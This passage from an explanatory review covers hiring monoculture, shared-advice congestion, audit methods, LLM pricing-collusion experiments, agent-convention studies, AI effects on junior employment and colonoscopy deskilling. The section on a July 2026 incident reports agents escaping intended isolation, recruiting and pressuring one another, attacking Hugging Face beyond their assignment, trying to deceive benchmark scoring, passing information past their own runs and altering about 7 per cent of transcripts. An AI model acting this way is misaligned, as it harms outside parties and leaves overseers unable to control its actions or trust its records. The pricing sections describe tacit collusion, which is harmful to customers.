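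An example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm, shows what can go wrong. The evaluators rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. Both sets of rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

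| The firm's choice | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 1.242 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gets a better result with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.236, compared with 1.242 if both had kept their evaluators, because the firm that hires second must take what is left of the same ranking. If the algorithm has overrated someone, that one mistake hurts both firms, whereas a separate evaluator would have offered a second opinion.

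Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen for evaluators of any accuracy under two conditions. A firm that hires second must do better with a fresh ranking than with an equally accurate one its rival has already used, and it must do better when its rival judges candidates less accurately.

The theorem proves that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large. In the example, the loss is about half of 1 per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm improves a little more. With an algorithm that ranks the best candidate first 64 per cent of the time, both firms would get 1.269. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can become in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. This finding is reassuring about the average quality of hiring,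 but it does not rule out harm to a person whom every employer rejects.

### Advice that fails when everyone takes it

In the hiring example, a choice that was right for each firm was wrong for both together. The same can happen with ordinary advice. Suppose 4,000 commuters drive into a city each morning. The main road always takes 60 minutes. A shortcut takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, so the 1,000 drivers who now use it take 30 minutes.

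A driver on the main road asks a chatbot for a faster route, and it recommends the short cut. The advice is correct and saves her half an hour. If all 4,000 drivers get the same advice and follow it, the short cut takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. The 3,000 drivers who switched gain nothing, and the 1,000 who were already using the short cut lose half an hour each.

The drivers as a whole would do best if 2,000 of them took each road. They would then spend 200,000 minutes driving in total, compared with 210,000 before the advice and 240,000 if everyone follows it. But the chatbot would have to send half of the drivers down a road that takes 20 minutes longer than the other. A reviewer who checked those answers one at a time would mark them as mistakes, so red teaming of single conversations could penalise the advice that minimises total driving time.

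The degree advice causes harm in the same way, except that school-leavers take years to discover that their chosen field is overcrowded. A chatbot could vary its recommendations among subjects that suit a student almost equally well, which would leave each student only slightly worse off. The trade-off is harder when one option is clearly better. Jain and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, have argued that decisions should be partly random when machine learning helps to distribute something scarce.

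There is little direct evidence that chatbots' advice has caused crowding of this kind. The arithmetic is sound, but the amount of crowding depends on how many people ask the same question, get the same answer and act on it before conditions change. A navigation system can use current traffic data to change its advice within minutes, while a chatbot's advice about degrees may not reflect a glut of graduates until someone retrains it.

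### Finding the pattern before release

Developers can look for some of these harms before they affect any user. In a paired-prompt audit, testers write a prompt, make a copy that differs in one detail, such as a name or an age, and compare the answers. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending them matched job applications. The method compares sessions, as the theory of hyperproperties requires.

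Matching the prompts also makes the audit more efficient. With 39,000 unrelated prompts in each arm, testers could detect a one-point difference in how often the chatbot recommends an interview. If the two versions of a matched prompt lead to different recommendations in only 10 per cent of pairs, about 7,800 pairs are enough:

7.84 × (0.10 − 0.01²) / 0.01² ≈ 7,800.

An audit of one model can find that model's bias, but to find monoculture, testers have to give the same applicants to several models and count how many applicants every model rejects. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already hold many models' answers to the same questions, so their operators could track shared errors with little extra work. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but researchers have rarely examined correlations between different firms' systems. One firm could hardly do this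 alone, because it does not know whom its competitors reject. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits across firms.

To test for homogenisation, a developer could ask its model a set of open-ended questions many times, sort the answers by idea, and report the effective number of ideas and the share of answers that give the most common one. It should report the same figures for people's answers and for the leading rival models.

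Developers may also be able to increase variety simply by rewording prompts. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried this, for instance by asking for a metaphor other than the one most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers they could classify to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more of the answers were impossible to classify. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

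All these audits examine outputs, which are first-order effects. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using a system. An audit can show that a chatbot recommends nursing to nearly everyone, but finding out whether students then enrol requires a study of the students.

### Editing, competition and the benefits of agreement

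People often keep their own judgement when a model disagrees with them, which reduces the model's influence but does not eliminate it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in only 0.3 per cent of the cases where it agreed, so nearly all the changes were towards the AI's answer.

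Editing may protect people even less when they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with AI suggestions moved from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. They still made choices, but from options the model had generated. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a Particle.news summary of the paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports that even participants who did not accept the suggested text moved towards the view it expressed.

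Competition between models helps more. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 75 per cent of applicants got no interview when all 20 employers used one model for the same job, because every employer interviewed the same quarter of applicants. A random mix of models reduced this to about 20 per cent, still far above the 0.3 per cent that independent decisions would produce.

Uniformity also has benefits. In the same simulation, employers hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than a random mix did. Successful applicants got jobs they liked more when all employers used one model, because the people it favoured could choose from several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which helps people who have little time to apply. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made someone about seven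 times as likely to get a job if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model.

These results weaken the claim that monoculture is bad for workers in general. Employers fill a similar number of jobs whether or not they share a model, so sharing one mainly changes who gets the jobs. However, the job satisfaction figure covers only people who found jobs, and a shared model is more likely to exclude the same people each time.

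Less variety is sometimes good, as when every chatbot gives the same correct dose of a painkiller. Variety is valuable when a question has several good answers and people benefit from choosing different ones, as with careers, research ideas or stories. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* similarly argues that the effects of AI on creative work depend on the users, the task and how they work together.

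### Which studies measured harm

The word "harm" covers very different findings in this research.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Harm to real people |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Similarity of models' answers | Not measured |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Similarity and number of ideas | Not measured |
| Doshi and Hauser | Similarity and quality of people's stories | Not measured; individual stories improved |
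| Kim and colleagues | Shared errors and simulated hiring | Simulated only |
| Bone and colleagues | Choices between invented applicants | Simulated only |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes of people after writing | A real change in attitudes, not shown to be harmful |

Researchers could probably measure real harm most easily in hiring. With applicants' consent, they could follow several thousand people through a year of job applications and record which screening software each employer used, which employers would have to disclose. They could then compare people whose applications all went through one company's software with similar people who applied for similar jobs but were screened by several companies' software. If the first group were more often rejected by every employer they applied to, the difference would measure the harm from monoculture.

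## Groups of agents: laboratory experiments and real incidents

In the hiring simulations, employers' models made the same mistakes without interacting with one another. When agents do interact, each one responds to what the others do, and a group can cause harm even if every agent has passed its tests. Researchers study this by putting several agents into a simulated market or game. Since July 2026 they have also had a real incident to study, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents together attacked another company.

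### How agents that pass their tests fail together

Testers usually check an agent in an environment that does not react to it. Suppose a bookseller's agent keeps its price 2 per cent below a rival's. The rival has no copy in stock and would have to buy one to fill an order, so its agent sets its price 10 per cent above the bookseller's. Each rule is sensible if the other price stays fixed. Together they multiply the price by 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078 in each round, so a $20 book costs about $190 after 30 rounds.

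Agents can also cause trouble by imitating each other. If an office's scheduling agents copy whatever gets a quick reply, and one of them gets a quick reply by marking a request as urgent, all of them will soon mark every request as urgent, and the label will no longer help anyone tell which requests are.

Agents may also compete for a shared resource. For example, 100 agents might each want one seat in a 300-seat theatre and reserve three while they compare prices. Each agent is shopping carefully for its own customer, but the next customer finds the show sold out, although 200 seats will soon be free again. Agents can also respond strategically to each other, as the two hotels' agents did when each stopped cutting rates because the other always matched the cut.

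*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Two agents that manage a clinic's stock each leave the vaccine order to the other |
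| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Ticket agents reserve spare seats and shut out other customers |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Two hotels' agents keep room rates high |

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents loyal to their owners can still come into conflict, because the owners may want different things. Making agents more cooperative would not solve every problem either. Better communication would help the clinic's agents, but it might also help the hotels' agents keep their rates high.

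### Two sellers without an agreement

A small calculation shows why collusion needs no agreement. It uses the market from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales in each period are

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

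and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 at the end of the formula represents customers who buy from neither seller.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Units sold in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 | 94 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 | 73 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41 | $20 | 84 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its own price, so economists treat this as the competitive outcome. A single company that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. Two separate sellers have a reason to charge less, because either could cut its price to $1.66 while the other stayed at $1.92 and earn $41 instead of $34.

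But suppose A expects B to answer a cut by dropping to the competitive price. A would then earn $41 in the first period and $22 in the next, a total of $63, compared with $68 if it kept its price at $1.92. A is better off keeping its price, and so is B. Economists call this tacit collusion. Customers pay 31 per cent more than under competition and buy fewer units.

A's log for a typical period would show that both sellers charged $1.92 and that A earned $34. It might also contain a note advising against a price cut, which would look like ordinary caution. B's log would look the same. Even someone who read both logs would not find the threat that keeps prices high, because neither agent retaliates until the other cuts its price. To detect the threat, testers have to make one agent cut its price and watch how the other responds.

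### What pricing agents did

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 each set the price for one of the two sellers over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both sellers' prices from the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not send messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer program.

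The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine its profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would have chosen, and to total profits close to the highest possible. A reviewer would probably have approved either set of instructions.

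To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers searched the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences contained one, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then reset earlier runs to a chosen period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent continue. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had originally.

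This experiment is good evidence that such a sentence can raise prices. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains most of the original result, since fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned price wars, and Fish and colleagues call this fear only a contributing factor. The pattern of prices does support their view that it contributed. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several periods.

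Economists had already found that simpler learning programs could reach high prices, but those programs needed long training and competitors could exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that sellers can skip the long training with a language model because they can give it ordinary written instructions. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the two sellers faced different demand or used different pricing algorithms.

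Agents can also collude without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them.

### The same model can compete or collude

High prices should be harder to sustain when sellers offer identical products, because the cheapest seller gets every customer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first confirmed this with seven conventional learning programs. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had prices in the competitive region. One program was an exception, and two copies of it kept prices near the maximum, so high prices do not require a language model.

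The researchers then tested language models deployed in different ways. In one arrangement, the agent read the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a single price each period. Two such agents kept prices high even though the products were identical. In another arrangement, the agent read a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 periods, set the probability of charging each possible price. Two such agents moved their prices towards the competitive level.

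Combining different arrangements could produce a third pattern, in which one agent held its price high and the other learned to sell just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some customers back. Both prices could stay above cost without ever settling, so a tester who looked for two steady, matching prices would miss this pattern.

Sellers have a reason to use such agents. The language models earned more against conventional programs that learn only from their own profits, because they adapted faster. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that could calculate what every possible price would have earned.

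Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a seller deploys an agent as well as the model and its instructions. Their result limits what Fish and colleagues' experiment can show about real markets, because language models don't always collude when they interact, and nobody knows how real sellers most often deploy them. Both experiments also leave out much that keeps real prices down, such as new sellers entering the market.

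### A bias that appears after the first move

Pricing agents have opposing interests, but agents with a common interest can also develop behaviour that a test of one agent would miss. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five turns and was not told that it belonged to a group.

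With each of the four models tested, all the agents in a group eventually settled on the same letter. Larger groups of 200 did too. Some letters won much more often than others, although all should have been equally likely to win. With two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, this happened even though agents showed no significant preference on their first move. The researchers had only 27 runs of the ten-letter game for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Llama 2, so the figures for individual letters are rough.

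A simpler game with the letters Q and M shows where the bias came from. A Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first move, which was not significantly different from half, and 56.3 per cent of the time by its third. Agents usually repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a failure, but they were more likely to return to M than to Q. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each success with the group's favourite letter then made agents more likely to choose it again.

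Single agents therefore did have the bias, but only once they had a history. Testers could have found it by giving one agent an invented history, if they had known which one to invent. With ten letters, each turn has 100 possible outcomes, so five remembered turns allow 10 billion different histories. Letting agents play one another shows testers which histories actually occur.

Ashery and colleagues also examined whether a few agents could change an established convention by always using the other letter. The share of agents needed depended heavily on the model and the letter. With Llama 3, one agent in a group of 48, about 2 per cent, was enough in one case. With Llama 2, it took as much as 67 per cent of the group. An attacker might exploit a group that so few agents can sway, and a safety test with one model would reveal little about another.

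Critics have argued that these results might come from data leakage, meaning that the models had read about such games during training and were repeating what they had read. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers defend their work but accept that more is needed. Leakage could explain why the agents reach agreement, but it less obviously explains why they prefer M to Q after the same kind of failure. The agents' behaviour also matters to a company that deploys them, wherever they learned it.

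Nobody is harmed when 24 agents agree on a letter, but the researchers want to repeat the experiment with norms about gender, race and other social categories, where this kind of bias could cause harm.

### A marketplace that rewards speed

Real agents will often deal with many others in one place. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for a meal or a contractor among 300 invented businesses. A customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. It succeeded only if it bought everything the customer wanted from a business with the right features, such as outdoor seating, and it did better the less it paid.

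When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Part of the explanation may be that agents tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A reviewer who saw one customer get a suitable meal at a fair price would find nothing wrong. Across the market, though, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from offering better food or lower prices.

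This is a weaker example of multi-agent harm than the pricing experiments, because testers could find the bias by sending one agent several equally good offers in sequence. The simulated market is more useful for estimating how much such a bias harms everyone else. It can't yet show whether businesses would start competing on speed, because none of its agents learned from earlier rounds. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing one.

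### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

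Three hours after the first message on their main message board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that could be traced to a single coordinator.

They also developed conventions, much as the agents in the naming game had. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from interfering with shared work. Two agents apparently thought of a personal mailbox independently. Nobody used the first, but the second caught on and other agents copied it. These conventions did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

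Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

Much of this effort rested on the agents' shared but mistaken assumption that OpenAI would check how they had obtained their answers, as well as the answers themselves. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce answers that would have earned full marks, but they spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The mistake persisted even with hundreds of agents, perhaps because nearly all were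 copies of the same model and had read the same paper about the benchmark.

In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was closest to collusion, because the agents cooperated where OpenAI wanted them to work separately. Unlike in the case of the two hotels, a reviewer could have marked many of the individual transcripts as failures. A test of one agent with an impossible task might also have revealed that it would try to cheat, but it would not have shown that agents would recruit one another, divide up the work and sacrifice their own results.

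METR believes that the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have. For example, agents arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. But the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The incident also weakens the assumption that a transcript is a reliable record. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the record differ from what they had done. All the cases METR found were small, easily spotted experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

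METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and these agents made mistakes. About 95 per cent of the participants came from one unreleased research model, on which METR could not run its own tests. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the behaviour might come from training the model to collaborate in other situations. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, so the problem is probably not confined to this model.

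### Testing a group

Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A group test would run many agents together, with the memory and tools they will have when deployed, and measure the outcome for the whole group, such as the price customers pay. It would also need to include any infrastructure the agents share. A few days before the July attack, agents sent so many requests to a shared software store at OpenAI that it broke down.

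Testers can return a simulated group to an earlier state and run it again, which they cannot do with a group of people. Fish and colleagues did this when they reset a market and changed one agent's plans. A developer could similarly return to the moment before a group went wrong and remove one agent, message or channel. If the group then behaved well, the removed part would be a likely cause of the failure.

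The number of combinations is a serious obstacle to testing groups of agents. Ten models deployed in four ways make 40 kinds of agent and 820 possible pairs, counting pairs of the same kind. Testing every pair as thoroughly as Fish and colleagues tested each set of instructions would take 21 runs per pair, each with 300 periods and two decisions per period. That is about 10 million decisions for just two sellers in one market. Bichler and colleagues also consider testing every combination infeasible, so testers would have to choose the combinations most likely to occur in practice.

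That choice matters because existing experiments may make coordination look easier than it will be. Each group in the naming game consisted of copies of one model, as did nearly all of the group that attacked Hugging Face. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to have too little context, and suggests it may have helped that they were copies with similar tasks. Agents from different companies might misunderstand one another more often, which would make collusion harder but miscoordination more likely.

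Researchers therefore also need evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which companies that adopted AI pricing increased their profit margins faster than others. Collusion might explain this, but it might also be that AI helps companies judge what customers will pay, or that companies already planning to raise margins were more likely to buy the software.

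Airlines could provide a better test, since several, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Researchers could compare routes where only one airline uses such a tool with routes where all the competing airlines do. If the tools only help an airline understand its customers, fares should change on both kinds of route. If the tools are colluding, fares should rise mainly on routes where all the airlines use them.

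## Statistics on work, skill and public knowledge: slow effects on society

The proposed test of airline fares works because some routes have more AI pricing tools than others. Researchers look for slow effects on society in a similar way, by comparing occupations, clinics or websites that AI has affected heavily with similar ones it has affected less. They also need figures from before AI spread and a way to rule out other causes that arrived at about the same time.

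Most of these figures come from records that people keep for other reasons. Payroll companies record who is employed, clinics count the growths their doctors find, and websites store posts. Researchers can therefore use data from before a product existed, which a red team cannot do. Schwartz and colleagues place questions about employment over time under programme evaluation, the methods social scientists use to judge whether a policy has worked.

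### Four numbers and an assumption

The standard method is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure two groups before and after an event, then subtract the change in the less exposed group from the change in the more exposed one. They use the change in the less exposed group to estimate what would have happened to the more exposed group anyway.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those of the same age in the other three. The table sets employment at 100 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

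| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −21 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, it would have reached 110. It reached 89, and the researchers emphasise this 19 per cent shortfall.

The subtraction gives the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers cannot check it directly, because they cannot observe the United States without ChatGPT, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT was released.

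During the pandemic, young people's employment held up better in the occupations most exposed to AI, which are mostly office jobs, than in the least exposed. By mid-2020 the most exposed group had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It had lost that gain by November 2022 and has since lost about 17 points more. A researcher who used mid-2020 as the baseline would report a 30-point fall and blame AI for all of it, although about 13 of those points came from the end of the pandemic boom.

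Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal should have ended once normal levels were reached, but this decline continued for more than three years. That is a good answer to the pandemic explanation, but it does not rule out other lasting causes that began in about 2022.

### What the payrolls show about jobs

AI has not caused widespread job losses at the firms in this sample. Their total employment rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 per cent. These older workers are a useful second comparison because a general slump in an industry would probably have hurt them too.

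The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, so most of those affected are people who never got the job. The rate at which young workers in these occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where they mostly worked with the model. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for ages 22 to 25, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Higher interest rates don't obviously explain this pattern, though they could have reduced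 hiring.

The gap was also widest in the states where people used Claude most. This is weaker evidence, because those states may differ in other ways, such as how many people work from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations fell from 18 points to 9 when they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. If something else has harmed graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

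The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much smaller in a large US Census Bureau survey, at 2.2 points, than in the payroll data, at 13.2 points. The survey figure is compatible with no gap. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small new companies.

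The figures in the study's two editions are also not directly comparable. The first edition, in August 2025, reported a 13 per cent decline after adjusting for what happened at each firm, while the new figure is not adjusted. On the unadjusted measure, the gap widened over the year from 15 to 19 per cent, which is 4 points rather than the 6 suggested by comparing the two editions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe what happened and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

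### Remote work as a rival cause

The main rival explanation is that employers became reluctant to train people who work from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that new employees at home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes experienced candidates more attractive. The occupations that people can do from home are largely the ones most exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the rankings for remote work and AI exposure had a correlation of 0.77.

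Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to estimate how much the share of junior workers among new hires fell after 2022 for each extra standard deviation of exposure. The table gives their within-firm estimates in percentage points.

| Exposure | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
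| Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Generative AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

An analysis of AI alone would show a substantial effect, but most of it disappears when remote work is included, while the effect of remote work hardly changes. Lambert and Schindler also found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations. They do not claim that AI has had no effect on jobs, and their data end in 2025.

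AI exposure and the ability to work from home overlap so much that the result depends on the minority of occupations where they differ. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but cannot work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs people cannot do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. Adjusting for remote work reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points.

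They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés, mostly from LinkedIn, and classified seniority by job title and work history, while the payroll study used age. Nobody has yet shown which source is more accurate.

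Timing might help show whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist, argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. He bases this on a graph by Lambert and Schindler, who date the break to late 2022. Even that is early for AI to have had an effect, since only 3.7 per cent of US firms reported using it in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, but it could have deepened it later, and the payroll gap did keep growing.

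Other researchers also doubt that AI is the main cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that remote work helped explain rising unemployment among young graduates and that AI did not, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

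Unemployment among recent US graduates was 5.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). That figure alone does not show whether AI is a cause. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with young people without degrees. The graduates work in occupations more exposed to AI, yet unemployment has risen for both groups over the past three years. The institute concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak labour market. This is consistent with the payroll study, which found a decline in certain entry-level jobs but no general loss of work.

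Employers have cut back on hiring young people for office work, and AI probably accounts for some of the cut. Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, it is still unknown how much of the cut AI caused.

Whether the damage can be undone depends partly on the cause. If the cause is remote work, employers can reorganise it around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests. Hiring may also recover by itself. In a survey cited in *The Capability Transfer*, employers' median plan for hiring 2026 graduates went from a 2.4 per cent cut in the autumn to a 5.6 per cent increase in the spring. But someone who missed the first years of a career may never catch up, and a firm that trained few juniors in 2024 will be short of experienced staff in 2034.

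A developer could not have found the hiring gap in its own logs, because they don't record applicants whom nobody hires. The logs did show which tasks people were handing over to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed that information from Anthropic in addition to the payroll records.

### Skill: colonoscopies without the software

The most-cited evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Clinics already record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some clinics now use image-recognition software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. In 20 randomised trials, this software raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

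*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced the software. The clinics introduced it in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

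This study has only two of the four kinds of figure in the jobs table, because it includes no clinics that went without the software over the same months. If detection at such clinics had fallen from 28 to 25 per cent that winter, only half of the decline would need explaining. The trial's random dates allow a fair comparison of aided with unaided examinations, but not of December with September, so they do not solve this problem.

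The patients examined later were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But they could adjust only partly for the reason for the examination, because they did not know it for more than a third of the patients.

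The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for a study of this size to confirm this.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of such software. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure than the one used in the Polish study.

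| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

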